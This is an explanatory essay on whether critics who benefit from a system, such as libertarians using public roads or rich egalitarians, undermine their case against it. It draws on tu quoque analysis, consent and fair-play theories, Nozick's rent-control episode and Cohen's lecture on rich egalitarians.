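# Complicity and advocacy: whether benefiting from an unjust system undermines a person's case against it

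## What the objection says and the separate charges inside it

People who criticise a political or economic system usually live inside it, and many of them benefit from it. Libertarians drive on public roads, egalitarians keep high salaries, and some critics of a company are paid by it. Opponents often respond by pointing to how these critics live. The general form of this response is the suspect-position argument, that someone who benefits from a system is badly placed to advocate its opposite. Philosophers discuss parts of the argument under the headings of hypocrisy, blame and complicity, and psychologists have measured its effect on audiences.

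The best-known satire of the exchange is "Mister Gotcha", a comic that the American cartoonist Matt Bors posted on the site The Nib in September 2016. Know Your Meme's *We Should Improve Society Somewhat* describes its three scenes. A man sneers at someone for using an iPhone to complain about the pay of Apple's Chinese factory workers. He sneers at an early motorist for buying a car while wanting cars to have seat belts. Then he climbs out of a well to tell a medieval peasant, who thinks society should improve somewhat, "Yet you participate in society! Curious!" People on the left mostly post that last panel against conservatives, but the objection is not specific to any party. In Quillette's *In Defense of Political Hypocrisy*, a libertarian admits that libertarians scoff at rich socialists while using schools and infrastructure whose scope they oppose.

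Defenders of the critic tend to reply that the objection would silence everybody. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2014) pointed out that Canadians cannot get through a day without products made from petrochemicals, painkillers and cleaning supplies among them, so that on this reasoning no Canadian could criticise the fossil-fuel economy. That disposes of the crude version, on which any benefit at all disqualifies. It leaves open whether a large benefit, or one that the critic could easily refuse, might count for something. A more careful version runs:

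1. The critic holds that a system is unjust and advocates its opposite.
2. The critic benefits from the system or takes part in it.
3. The critic could give up the benefit or stop taking part.
4. Anyone who held the criticism sincerely and on good grounds would do so.
5. Therefore the critic is badly placed to advocate the opposite of the system.

Bors's peasant is funny because he plainly could not leave. For most real critics, whether they "could" stop taking part depends on what they would have to give up, which varies enormously. The phrase "badly placed" is also a weak point, because it is vague enough to cover several quite different accusations.

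### Five conclusions

Someone who presses the argument may want to establish any of these:

- The critic's view is false.
- The critic does not believe it.
- The critic has no standing to blame, that is, no right to blame a particular person for a particular wrong, even if he is correct that it is wrong.
- The critic lacks credibility: nobody will listen to him, or nobody should. (How far an audience believes an advocate may differ from how far it ought to.)
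- The critic is complicit: he shares responsibility for a wrong that others commit, by contributing to it or joining in its purpose.

Each charge against a landlord who campaigns for a rent cap can hold without the others. If the cap would shrink the supply of flats and hurt tenants, her view is false, even if she believes it, already charges the capped rent and has her audience's trust. If the cap would help and she charges the capped rent herself, but she privately doubts it and campaigns only to win a council seat, she is right but insincere. If she overcharged her tenants years ago, still makes excuses for it and reproaches a neighbour for the same thing, she has a poor claim to blame him, even though she is sincere, correct about rents and no longer harms any tenant. If she has always charged fair rents but tenants walk out when they hear that she owns flats, she has lost only her audience.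 Finally, she may charge the market rent to meet her mortgage, tell everyone so, and condemn herself along with the rest. She is then right, sincere, in a position to blame and trusted by tenants because she knows the trade, but she still takes part in what she calls wrong.

### "You too"

Argumentation theorists have focused most on the inference from the critic's conduct to the falsity of his view. They discuss it under the name *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), which means answering a criticism by pointing to the critic's own conduct. Aikin's *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (2008) uses the stock example of a father who smokes and tells his son that smoking is addictive and unhealthy. The son replies that the father smokes too, but this has no bearing on whether the father's claim is true. *Tu Quoque?* (2002), a paper in the proceedings of an argumentation conference,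 identifies two errors in the son's reply, if he means it as a refutation. He confuses the plausibility of a statement with facts about the person who makes it. He also tries to derive a norm from a fact, when the father can admit that he does wrong as well. These errors don't show that the father is right, because a bad argument against a claim is not evidence for it.

Aikin thinks the son may still have a point. Perhaps he means that his father's regular conduct is a better guide to what his father believes than his advice is, that his father is therefore insincere, and that nobody should take advice on the authority of an insincere adviser. This is a reasonable argument against relying on the father's word, but it doesn't show anything about tobacco. It also holds only under three conditions, which many popular accusations don't meet. First, the circumstances must match. A parent who sends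 a small child to bed at half past seven and stays up himself applies no double standard, because small children need more sleep. Second, the lapse must be a habit. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong and gives in once to a plate of ribs is weak-willed and quite possibly sincere. Third, the person's words and conduct must be close together in time, since an atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has merely changed his mind.

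Aikin only partly accepts that a critic's sincerity is irrelevant when he offers arguments instead of asking people to take his word. If the case for a course of action is so good, a listener may fairly wonder why the speaker ignores it, and may suspect him of picking his evidence. That suspicion has some weight when the audience cannot check the evidence, and much less when it can.

Conduct can also expose a double standard. Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011), in *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*, discuss American pundits who opposed same-sex marriage in the name of traditional marriage but had themselves divorced several times. Traditional norms, applied evenly, would have tied these men to their first wives, which they would not have accepted, so tradition cannot be their real standard. Anderson and colleagues reject the similar-looking argument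 that an opponent of the death penalty would change his mind if a murderer killed his child. Even if he would, grief distorts a person's sense of proportion, so his change of mind would not be evidence about just punishment. Their test is whether the change of circumstances would improve the critic's judgement or spoil it. This test is awkward for people who use the suspect-position argument, because someone who condemns a system that benefits him is judging against his own interest, and interest is the usual reason for distrusting a judge.

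A third legitimate use is to suggest that a proposal is too demanding. People who believe in a plan and have the means to follow it usually do. If its best-placed advocates do not, the plan may be impossible to follow, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The conservative writer Peter Schweizer argued this way against a series of prominent American liberals. Aikin answers with the example of a train robbery. If all the passengers rush the robber, they will overpower him, but a passenger who rushes him alone will get shot. A passenger who stays seated while urging everyone to attack together is not a hypocrite, and his staying seated is not evidence that the joint plan would fail.

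Aikin goes further and turns the charge around, a move he calls "tu quoque judo". Schweizer had complained that the linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky held investments in oil companies, military contractors and drug companies. Chomsky asked whether he should live in a cabin in Montana instead. Aikin suggests that if a man with every motive to invest cleanly cannot do so, that is evidence for his complaint about the economy. This argument works only to the extent that clean investment really is out of reach, so it doesn't help an investor who could move his savings out of arms makers at little loss.

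Bet On It's *The Argument from Hypocrisy*, which the economist Bryan Caplan first posted on Econlib (2012), is the one remaining serious attempt to show from people's conduct that their moral belief is false. Caplan starts from cases where many people say that something is wrong and almost all of them do it. He argues that sincere moral beliefs have some effect on behaviour, and that people are selfish but seldom do what they firmly believe is evil, so a very wide gap between what they say and what they do suggests that they hold the belief with little confidence. He imagines people who say that everyone must give all their surplus wealth to the poor but who give 3 per cent of their own. People also favour their own side's views, so if even the faithful cannot convince themselves of this one, it is probably mistaken.

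Caplan claims only to shift the probabilities, and to that extent he has a point. But his evidence is the behaviour of a whole group, and a listener can learn very little from one critic's salary. People who live off a practice also have a motive for doubting that it is wrong, so their low confidence may reflect their interests rather than the merits. The argument also applies only to a belief that doing something is wrong. A socialist who wants higher taxes for everyone has never said that it is wrong to pay only the legal rate, so there is no gap between his words and his conduct to explain.

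### Hypocrisy, benefit and the rules

People who make the accusation usually use the word "hypocrite". A hypocrite professes or enforces a standard while making an unjustified exception for himself. Failing to act on one's words is not enough, since, as Isserow and Klein observe, most people are inconsistent now and then because they change their minds or give in to temptation. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller describe two students, Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the American law-school admission test. If Jeff blames Kate, she can call him a hypocrite, but not convincingly if he feels remorse and blames himself as well. On their account, a hypocrite has culpably broken a norm and is readier to blame others for breaking it than to blame himself, without any reason for the difference. The remorseful Jeff shows moral weakness instead, because he failed to do what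 he sincerely believes he ought to have done, and he admits it.

Saying "I know, I'm part of the problem" may not always be enough to answer a charge of hypocrisy. Benjamin Rossi, in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, imagines a preacher who condemns gay sex, keeps having it, and feels real guilt each time. He then puts the matter out of his mind to protect his picture of himself as pious, and stays indignant at others who do the same. He blames himself but takes no responsibility, while demanding that others do. Rossi counts him a hypocrite, which seems right. *Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019) takes a dissenting view, that every case of hypocrisy reduces to either deception or weakness of will (*akrasia*). Even on that view, an accuser has to find out which of the two a case involves.

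People will condemn a mismatch between words and deeds even when they object to neither. Jeffers and Schaefer, in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, explain this reaction as a way of keeping moral signals honest. A vegan organisation that wants to hire a committed vegan cannot tell one from a meat-eater who says the right things at interview. If people punish hypocrites, claiming to be vegan becomes risky for the meat-eater but not for the vegan, so the claim becomes some evidence of commitment. If this is the norm's purpose, it properly applies to critics who pretend to abstain, but not to those who never claimed to, since they have sent no false signal.

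Accusers also tend to treat benefiting from a system as contributing to it. A beneficiary gains from a wrong or an unjust system, whether or not he contributes to it. Bors's iPhone owner gives money to the company he criticises, whereas someone who gets a tax cut from an unfair law gains without doing anything. A philosopher on the website AskPhilosophers argues that receiving such a tax benefit doesn't imply endorsing the system, and that giving it up would be admirable but not obligatory. It would be hypocritical to take the benefit while both believing it unjust and campaigning against reform.

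That last remark depends on a distinction between a person's conduct and their support for a change in the rules. In *How Not to Defend Private Schools*, the political theorist Swift would abolish Britain's private schools, partly because they draw affluent children out of the state system. He also holds that, while private schools exist, parents may use one if the available state school is inadequate, but only to get an education that is good enough. When the Labour politician Diane Abbott sent her son to a private school and called her decision indefensible, Swift defended it to the extent that she was only avoiding inadequate schools.

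The distinction does not settle everything, because a critic's conduct can be evidence about the facts his case rests on, even when he wants only new rules. In the United States, a similar quarrel concerned parents who buy houses near good schools and oppose vouchers, which let poorer families spend public money on private schooling. The philosopher Harry Brighouse, posting as Harry (2007), in *How Not to Be a Hypocrite*, saw no hypocrisy in parents who look after their own child and think vouchers do little for the poorest. The journalist Megan McArdle replied in the comments that their case against vouchers assumes that the choice of school makes little difference, and that they refute this by moving house. Brighouse answered that the schools that vouchers open to poor children are hardly better than the ones those children leave, and are not the suburban schools these parents pick. If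 he is right about the schools, the parents are consistent, but McArdle still had good reason to consider their conduct.

So it helps to ask in each case how hard it would be for the critic to leave the system. The peasant has nowhere to go, while the motorist who wanted seat belts could perhaps have walked. The harder it is to leave, the less a critic's staying shows about his beliefs. Great difficulty may also excuse his staying, which lessens the blame for an act that was still wrong, or even justify it, which means the act was not wrong.

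What the conduct contributes to the wrong also matters. This depends partly on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person refused it. It also matters whether the critic exempts himself from the standard he applies to other people, and what he asks of them. A man who campaigns for a law that would bind him along with everyone else demands nothing that he refuses to do, but if he tells his colleagues to resign on principle and keeps his own job, he demands a sacrifice that he refuses to make himself.

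## The opponent of the state who uses public roads

Libertarians think the state should do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts, and that taxing people for anything else violates their rights. Anarchists want no state at all. Both drive on public roads, many went to state schools, and a few sue people in state courts. A person's cost of exit is what he would have to give up to stop taking part in a system, and it differs a lot between roads, schools and courts. Someone who refused to use public streets could hardly buy food. Avoiding state schools costs money, but most people can avoid suing anyone.

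Critics of the libertarian have a better argument than "you too". They can argue that by accepting the state's benefits he has taken on an obligation to it, which his opposition violates. Philosophers have tried to derive that obligation from consent and from fairness.

### Staying as consent

The classic version of this argument is in *The Speech of the Laws*, an excerpt from Plato's dialogue *Crito*. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito urges him to escape. Socrates imagines the Laws of Athens confronting him as he leaves. They remind him that his parents married under them, that they saw to his education, and that they gave him a share in every good they could. They add that any adult Athenian who dislikes the city may leave with his property, so anyone who has seen how Athens works and stays has made an implied contract to obey. They say Socrates has less excuse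 than most, because he almost never left the city, had his children there, and could have proposed exile as his penalty at the trial.

Part of this speech is about gratitude, since the Laws compare themselves to a parent whom a son may not strike back, and the rest is about agreement. But the Laws demand that a citizen either obey them or convince them that they are wrong, and they complain that Socrates is about to do neither. A libertarian who pays his taxes and writes books against taxation obeys the law and tries to show that it is wrong.

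In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1689) uses the road user as an example of tacit consent. He held that only a man's own consent can subject him to a government, so he had to explain why people who never expressly consented must obey. He argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether he owns land there, takes a lodging for a week, or is "barely travelling freely on the highway". This obligation is narrower than people who quote the line tend to suggest. It lasts only as long as the enjoyment, and living quietly under a country's laws does not make someone a member of that society. A foreigner passing through must obey the laws while he is there, but Locke does not say he must also approve of the government.

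In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), Hume denied that residence shows consent. He argued that a man can consent only where he thinks the matter depends on his choice, and a poor peasant or artisan who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot choose to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Staying aboard does not show that the man freely accepts the captain's authority. Hume also imagined a usurper who keeps such good order for ten years that nobody even murmurs against him. The people hate what he did and live under him because they must, so Hume thought it silly to say that they have promised him allegiance.

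Hume's reply is weaker for people who can easily emigrate. He grants that a foreigner who settles in a country, already knowing its laws, comes closest to giving tacit consent, and a libertarian professor with job offers on three continents is more like that foreigner than like the poor artisan. The professor can answer that every country he might move to also has taxes. Hume's comparison to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea, fits an anarchist nearly exactly, because an anarchist has no stateless place to move to.

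Hume thought that people ought to obey their government because society could not survive otherwise, whether or not they had promised to obey. If he was right, using public roads is irrelevant to this duty, because a hermit who never used them would have it too.

### Fair play

The argument from fairness holds that someone who accepts the benefits of a joint scheme can owe a share of the effort, even if he never agreed to contribute. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, credits H.L.A. Hart with its first concise statement. Hart wrote in 1955 that people who restrict their liberty by following the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefited. In 1964 John Rawls spelled out the conditions under which accepting benefits creates this duty. The scheme must be just and mutually beneficial, it must depend on the cooperation of nearly everyone,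 at some sacrifice to each, and a person must be able to enjoy the benefits without doing his part.

Simmons illustrates the point with a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure. Suppose the pressure would hold even if half the members watered. A member who turns on his sprinkler does no damage, but he still takes advantage of neighbours who obey the ban. This seems a more serious challenge to the libertarian than Locke's, because it concerns what other people have given up and doesn't rely on a fictional agreement by the libertarian.

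Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism, that people cannot create an obligation by giving someone benefits unasked and then demanding something in return. He imagines that your neighbours find a public-address system and start broadcasting entertainment to the neighbourhood. They draw up a rota on which each adult, including you, runs the programme for one day. You have sometimes opened your window to listen and have enjoyed the music and the jokes. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks that you don't have to give up your day, since you may well have preferred having neither the programme nor the duty to having both.

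This example depends on Simmons's distinction between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. He imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and injects him with an experimental drug that turns out to make him stronger and cleverer. The man has benefited, but it would be an abuse of language to say that he accepted anything. Simmons says that to accept a benefit, a person must have wanted it when he received it, made some effort to get it, or at least not tried to avoid it. His test is stricter for benefits that reach everybody anyway. The person must take them willingly and knowingly, and Simmons doubts that most citizens do.

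The driver has a weaker defence than Nozick's listener, because the broadcast reaches the listener without any action on his part, while the driver gets the benefit only by choosing to use the road. The driver can reply that he pays fuel tax, and that he would have bought the service from a private seller if the state had left room for one. A libertarian quoted in *Am I a Hypocrite?* (2015), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, makes the second reply with a more extreme case, a hypothetical country where all medicine is public and private practice is illegal. Hardly anyone would think that a critic of this arrangement loses his right to see a doctor. If he did, a government could suppress criticism of any service by outlawing its competitors.

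The libertarian might also say that fair play doesn't bind him because the scheme is unjust. Rawls's definition would allow this, since it requires the scheme to be just. Simmons finds no good argument for that requirement, and thinks the intuition behind fair play survives even among criminals, who can cheat one another by doing less than their fair share of the work. He suggests that what each person owes should be proportional to what he gets out of the scheme. On this view the rich libertarian owes more than the poor one, and neither can escape the obligation by calling the state unjust.

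The most important things that states provide are public goods, such as national defence, which people receive whether they want them or not. Klosko argues in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* that declining such goods therefore has different implications from declining something a person could go without. Elsewhere he defends the view that some public goods are so indispensable that everyone can be presumed to want them. This is plausible for defence but much less so for a subsidised opera house. The libertarian writer Powell concedes more than Nozick did, then asks to whom the debt is owed. Perhaps a person who gains from his neighbours' sacrifices should make sacrifices for them, but he might do this better by working as a carpenter or looking for a cure for cancer than by paying taxes.

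### Obeying, paying and keeping quiet

If one of these arguments works, the libertarian has a duty to obey the law or to pay his share, and he wrongs his fellow citizens if he evades his taxes while driving on the roads. But it doesn't follow that he must stop saying the roads should be private.

Fair play would forbid criticism only if silence were one of the burdens that others carried. Citizens of a democracy criticize the state all the time, so a libertarian who joins in takes no unfair advantage of them. Silence can be part of the arrangement in other cases, such as a price-fixing ring. A member who has profited from the others' silence may, on Simmons's view, owe them something, but the customers they cheated have a much stronger claim on him.

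So the arguments from accepted benefits count against the tax evader but not the tax critic. They also don't settle whether the critic is right, since a person can be obliged to obey a bad law.

### Restitution, and the rule against lobbying

Ayn Rand, the novelist and advocate of laissez-faire capitalism, reversed the suspect-position argument. In her 1966 essay "The Question of Scholarships" she argued that only opponents of public scholarships have a right to take them. The Ayn Rand Institute's *Government Grants and Scholarships* reproduces her reasoning, which is that taxation takes people's property by force, so a scholarship returns some of it to a victim. In her view, a student may accept the money as long as he regards it as restitution and opposes every form of the welfare state, but a student who supports public scholarships endorses the robbery and so has no claim. Rand admitted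 that this sounds paradoxical and blamed the contradictions of the welfare state.

One difficulty for the theory is that a victim of theft may recover only what he lost, but an eighteen-year-old has usually paid little tax and a scholarship may be worth a great deal. Rand answered that nobody can compute an individual's losses, and that by college age a student has already paid more than the scholarship in hidden taxes. The second claim is hard to believe when the degree is expensive. Another difficulty is that tax money comes partly from other people who object to the tax, so Rand's student takes some of their money. If a burglar robs two houses and gives one victim the other's silver, the recipient has not got his own property back.

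Rand's principle explains her own conduct. GOOD's *Conservative Darling Ayn Rand Died Loving Government Handouts* reports that she collected Social Security and Medicare under the name Ann O'Connor, using her husband's surname. Its source is an interview with Evva Pryor, a social worker who arranged the payments as a consultant to Rand's law firm. Ghate (2014), in *The Myth about Ayn Rand and Social Security*, replies that people who call this hypocrisy have not looked up her stated principles. He seems right about the hypocrisy charge, because Rand had published her view of such benefits years before she fell ill. But Pryor also recalled that Rand was reluctant and didn't think an individual should take help, which is a bit odd if she saw the payments as money she was owed.

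A more common libertarian rule is that one may use a benefit but must not lobby for it. The economist David Henderson describes on Econlib how he arrived at this rule. As a student, he quit a well-paid job in a government-run national park on principle. After a summer of reading Rand, he began to think he should leave his state-funded university too. Then he noticed that the same principle would stop him from walking on the pavement. He decided to use what the government funds, keep criticising it, and never argue for funding he thought wrong. He went on to teach at the Naval Postgraduate School, a government institution, and says he has never advocated its existence.

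Henderson was replying to a reader who had asked whether Bryan Caplan, a libertarian at another state university, would take cash from a burglar he met coming out of a stranger's house. Henderson answered that you can call the police on a burglar but not on a government, so arguing against the taking is the best anyone can do. Another reader objected that being unable to stop a theft is a poor reason to share in the proceeds. In this reader's version, the burglar is masked and will get away regardless, and other passers-by will take the money if you don't. Most people would still refuse it, and the reader added that an economist with a doctorate can find private work.

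A better defence starts from the fact that the libertarian must pay taxes. Cholbi (2016), who defended taking tax breaks on AskPhilosophers, compares the tax system to a game with unfair rules. Someone who has to play may use the rules that favour him even if he thinks them unfair. This argument justifies using roads, schools and museums fairly well, but it justifies taking a state salary less well, because nobody has to work for the state.

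Sanford Ikeda, who wrote the FEE article, had spent his career at state-funded universities and was uneasy about it. One colleague told him that the job would exist whether or not he took it. Another said that a service is legitimate if a free market would have supplied it anyway. Ikeda's doubt is that if a free market would support one million jobs in higher education and taxpayers fund ten million, nine in ten of those workers could not have had such a job in a free society, and none of them can tell which group he is in. He also mentions jobs that might not exist at all without the state, such as administering its welfare programmes. He thinks there is a line between acceptable and unacceptable state jobs, but that it becomes harder to see as government grows.

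### Nozick and his landlord

In the 1980s Nozick rented an apartment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from Erich Segal, who wrote the novel *Love Story*. Segal was charging more than the city's rent control law allowed, and Nozick used the law against him. Sanchez (2003), in *Nozick's Apartment*, says Nozick extracted a settlement of more than $30,000, and Nyhan (2005), in *Anarchy, State, and Rent Control*, gives the same figure from an article in The New Republic. Schmidtz (2024), in *My Dinner with Nozick*, writes that Nozick won a lawsuit, which may be a loose description of the same outcome.

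According to Schmidtz, when Nozick first complained, Segal waved a copy of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* in his face and declared that Nozick had waived his right to object. Nozick answered that if he had waived it, he would have been the first to know. Segal told him to sue. Segal's claim was legally hopeless, since a person who opposes a statute is still subject to it and protected by it. Sanchez is also puzzled that some supporters of rent control attacked Nozick when they should have been angry with Segal, who was overcharging a tenant.

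Nozick is harder to defend by his own standards. Henderson's rule permits what he did because he hadn't lobbied for rent control, which suggests that the rule is too lenient. It leaves out a distinction that Sanchez draws. He sees no problem with a libertarian taking a general benefit that he thinks the state shouldn't offer, but Nozick used state power to extract money from one particular person, which Sanchez compares to reporting a neighbour for drug use or illegal gambling. Rand's theory doesn't justify Nozick's conduct either, because Segal had not taken his taxes. If Nozick had agreed to the rent, the money belonged to Segal on Nozick's own view of contracts.

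Nozick did not defend his use of rent control laws. When Sanchez asked him about it in a 2001 interview (*Robert Nozick's Final Interview*), Nozick said that irritation with Segal's representatives had led him to invoke "rent control laws that I opposed and disapproved of", and that he had known at the time he would regret it. He added that "sometimes you have to do what you have to do". When they went over the transcript, Sanchez understood him to mean that it was wrong, that he had known it was wrong, and that Segal and his lawyers had made him too angry to care. This is fairly ordinary moral weakness rather than hypocrisy. Nyhan, who is not a libertarian, thought the episode made Nozick look much worse but did not weaken his arguments.

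### What taking a benefit reveals about belief

Some of Nozick's colleagues concluded instead that he no longer believed in libertarianism. He told Schmidtz that the lawsuit was about testosterone, but that people who had not spoken to him in years became friendly, and he was too tired of being vilified to correct them. They also had evidence from his 1989 book, in which he called his earlier position seriously inadequate. But he told Sanchez that he had never stopped calling himself a libertarian and had only become less hardcore.

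How much an observer should infer from conduct like this depends on how much more often insincere critics engage in it than sincere ones do. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an observer is initially 70% confident that a critic of the state is sincere. Among 1,000 such critics, he expects 700 to be sincere and 300 to merely profess the view. Suppose also that 95% of the sincere critics and all of the insincere ones use public roads, and that 40% of the sincere and 95% of the insincere take some optional subsidy.

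| What the critic does | Sincere critics who do it | Insincere critics who do it | Chance that he is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses public roads | 665 | 300 | 69% |
| Takes the subsidy | 280 | 285 | about 50% |
| Declines the subsidy | 420 | 15 | 97% |

Learning that he uses the roads lowers confidence in his sincerity by one percentage point, while learning that he takes the subsidy lowers it by twenty, because nearly everybody uses the roads whatever they believe. Declining the subsidy is even more informative, since hardly any insincere critics would do it. When a critic can easily refuse a benefit, refusing it is a good way to show that he means what he says, even if he has no duty to refuse.

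The 40% figure is based on the assumption that most sincere critics think they should turn the subsidy down, but Rand's followers think they should take it. If 90% of sincere critics would take it on principle, then 630 sincere and 285 insincere ones do, and taking it leaves confidence at 69%, the same as using the roads did. An observer therefore can't learn anything from a critic's acceptance of a benefit without knowing what the critic's principles imply about taking it. A principle that the critic published years earlier, as Rand did, is also much better evidence of sincerity than one he first states after a journalist discovers that he took the money.

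### What innocent beneficiaries owe

A sincere critic who has broken no rule might still owe something to the people at whose expense he gained. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Fullinwider imagined a man who comes home from holiday to find his driveway newly paved. His neighbour had paid for the work, but an enemy of the neighbour had switched the instructions so that the builders paved the wrong drive. Fullinwider thought the man owes his neighbour nothing, because he neither committed the wrong nor chose to gain from it.

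Daniel Butt disagrees in "On Benefiting from Injustice" (2007). He argues that condemning an injustice seriously means wanting to see its effects undone. Someone who says a neighbour was wronged but keeps the whole gain while the neighbour goes uncompensated doesn't take his own condemnation seriously. If the wrongdoer cannot or will not pay, the beneficiary should, up to the point where he no longer gains from the injustice. Butt's argument applies especially to critics of a system, who have already condemned it publicly.

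Critics of Butt doubt that the source of the gain matters. Carl Knight objects that an innocent beneficiary of injustice has simply had good luck. Of two equally rich farmers, one might owe his good harvest to a stream that a third party wrongfully diverted years ago, and the other to the weather. Neither did anything wrong, and it is not obvious why only the first should help the farmer whose land dried up. Butt can answer that only the first has something that would otherwise have gone to the victim. That seems right when one person's gain is the other's loss, as with the driveway. It is much less clear for a road, which the libertarian has usually helped pay for and from which nobody can say whether he gained overall.

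Macleod (2012), in *If You're a Libertarian, How Come You're So Rich?*, turns from public benefits to private wealth and reaches a harsher verdict. The title plays on a book by the socialist philosopher G.A. Cohen about whether rich egalitarians must give their money away. Macleod thinks Nozick's own theory leaves the rich libertarian in more trouble than the rich socialist. On that theory, a person justly owns what he acquired without wronging others or received by voluntary transfer from someone who justly owned it. If past holders broke these rules, the injustice must be put right. Conquest, slavery and theft helped to produce the present distribution of property, so a rich libertarian who has never cheated anyone still can't show that he justly owns his wealth.

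To estimate how much the libertarian should give up, Macleod uses a rule of thumb that Nozick himself suggested. Victims of injustice generally end up worse off, and the poorest group is the most likely to include their descendants. Without better records, one might therefore organise society so that its poorest group does as well as possible. Macleod infers that inequalities are presumptively unjust and that the libertarian's excess is roughly whatever he holds above an equal share. He should not keep this excess, just as he should not keep goods he knows were stolen. He cannot justify keeping it on the grounds that other rich people keep theirs, or that he does not know exactly who owns it, because it still belongs to someone else.

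A rich socialist, unlike the libertarian, can say that her country's laws have democratic legitimacy even where they are unjust, that she gives some of her money to the cause, and that she will bear the full cost once everybody does. Macleod calls her conduct decent, meaning permissible but short of good. Because the libertarian denies that a majority vote can make an unjust holding legitimate, on Macleod's account the libertarian violates other people's rights every day he keeps the excess.

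Nozick leaves him slightly more room than this. On the same page as the rule of thumb, Nozick allowed that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state in the short run. A libertarian could campaign for a single act of redistribution and pay when the law required it, much as the socialist does. Macleod anticipates something like this and answers that the libertarian would deeply regret creating such a state and knows that his fellow citizens don't want one. But that lack of support affects only his chances of success, and the socialist's chances may be no better. The real difference is that only the socialist can call her holdings legitimate in the meantime.

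The inference from being poor to being a victim is weaker. Someone who arrived last year with nothing and built up a business would owe the same amount as the heir to a plantation, though their money has a quite different history. Macleod admits that some of today's rich might have been even richer without the injustice, and that nobody can find out which ones.

Hume thought this kind of inquiry was hopeless. He wrote that the title to any land or house, if traced back, rests at some point on fraud or injustice, so society has to stop asking at some stage. A libertarian who defends markets by their results can accept that and keep his money. Nozick's followers can't do so as easily, because they object to taxation on the basis of property rights that depend on history. They apply a double standard if they examine the history of the tax collector's claim but not the history of their own.

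## The egalitarian who stays rich

Macleod judged the rich socialist less harshly than the rich libertarian, partly because the socialist can promise to pay her full share once everybody else does. Cohen, himself a well-paid socialist, was less sure that this excuses her. He took up the problem in *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, one of his Gifford Lectures, which Wolff (2011) dates to 1996. The lecture also appeared as an article, *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're so Rich* (2000). Cohen told his audience that he earned much more than the average person and gave away only a small fraction of his income.

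Rich egalitarians had puzzled Cohen since his childhood among Montreal communists. One of them, a property magnate Cohen calls David B., told him how wonderful it was to see Soviet factories running without capitalists. They were sitting in David B.'s plush office, in a building he owned. In the 1970s Cohen heard Harold Lever, a millionaire Labour politician, on a phone-in show. The Labour Party was close to insolvency, and a caller asked why Lever did not pay off its debt, since he would still have plenty left. Lever never answered, and the host didn't think he should.

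Cohen thought that three statements were true of the rich communists he had known:

1. A believes in equality.
2. A is rich, and does not give a relevant amount of the money away.
3. A believes that his behaviour is not out of line with his own principles.

He wanted to know whether anyone can consistently combine the two statements. The second is about keeping money rather than earning it, because someone who earns a lot could still use the money to promote equality.

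Cohen did not doubt that these people believed in equality. He thought people easily do what they believe is wrong, and that they can show they hold a norm by sincerely criticising others or regretting their own conduct, as well as by obeying it. A rich man may say that he is no saint but is about as good as most people, and that he at least has the right belief. Cohen called this a decent defence of the man's sincerity. But the man is admitting that he fails to live up to his principles, so he gives up the third statement and offers an excuse rather than the justification Cohen was looking for. Cohen also left aside how much blame such people deserve, which is separate from whether their position is consistent.

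Pleasants (2023), in *If You're an Egalitarian … So What?*, recalls thinking that Cohen was too quick to set aside the question of whether rich egalitarians are really egalitarians. Still, setting it aside lets anyone examine whether a rich man's stated reasons for equality also apply to his own wealth, without having to find out what he privately believes, which is hard to do.

### Why she opposes inequality

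A rich egalitarian might say that her preference for an equal society has no implications for how she should live in an unequal one. Cohen granted that this position is logically consistent but thought that its consistency proves very little. He imagined a society where everybody lives by an egalitarian norm except her and one stubborn rich anti-egalitarian. Even there, she could say without contradicting herself that she need not follow the norm because her society would stay unequal anyway. Her defence depends on whether keeping the money fits her reason for wanting equality.

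Suppose a rich egalitarian hates inequality because it divides people. In a country with eighty million poor people and twenty million rich ones, giving her money away would barely change the division. Cohen agreed that hating the division is a reason to want equality, but he asked what makes it hateful, since nobody hates the division between redheads and brunettes. Part of his answer was that the poor can understandably feel wronged by it, which makes injustice part of the objection again. But he thought her position was consistent if she sincerely denied that injustice was any part of her reason.

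Or suppose she wants as many people as possible to have enough for a good life. She may say that she cannot tell whose life her gift would raise to that level, and that giving might leave her own life below it. This is a better defence for a professor than for a millionaire, who could pay for an operation that gives a miserable person a good life and still have plenty left. She can also answer that thinking something good does not oblige her to bring it about. Cohen's example is that he might think London would look better with more neo-Gothic buildings without having a duty to join a society that campaigns for them.

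Someone who opposes inequality as unjust cannot use these answers. Whatever innocent beneficiaries may owe in general, she has already said that her extra money comes from an injustice, and she could give it to people who suffer from that injustice. Cohen thought she needs an excuse or justification for keeping it, and he spent most of the lecture on the ones people offer.

### A drop in the ocean

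One defence is that her gift would be too small to matter. Cohen replied that nobody should expect to change a whole society single-handedly, and that a rich person can make a huge difference to a fair number of people. If five million people are in desperate need, rescuing twenty of them is a tiny part of the job but still important. Besides, nearly all rich egalitarians already give something, so they can't dismiss a larger gift as too small to bother with.

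The defence works better for someone who values equality for its own sake, because one donor can barely change how equal a country is. Cohen guessed that most egalitarians mainly want the badly off to be better off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. The defence works less well for prioritarians, because each gift can achieve part of what they want.

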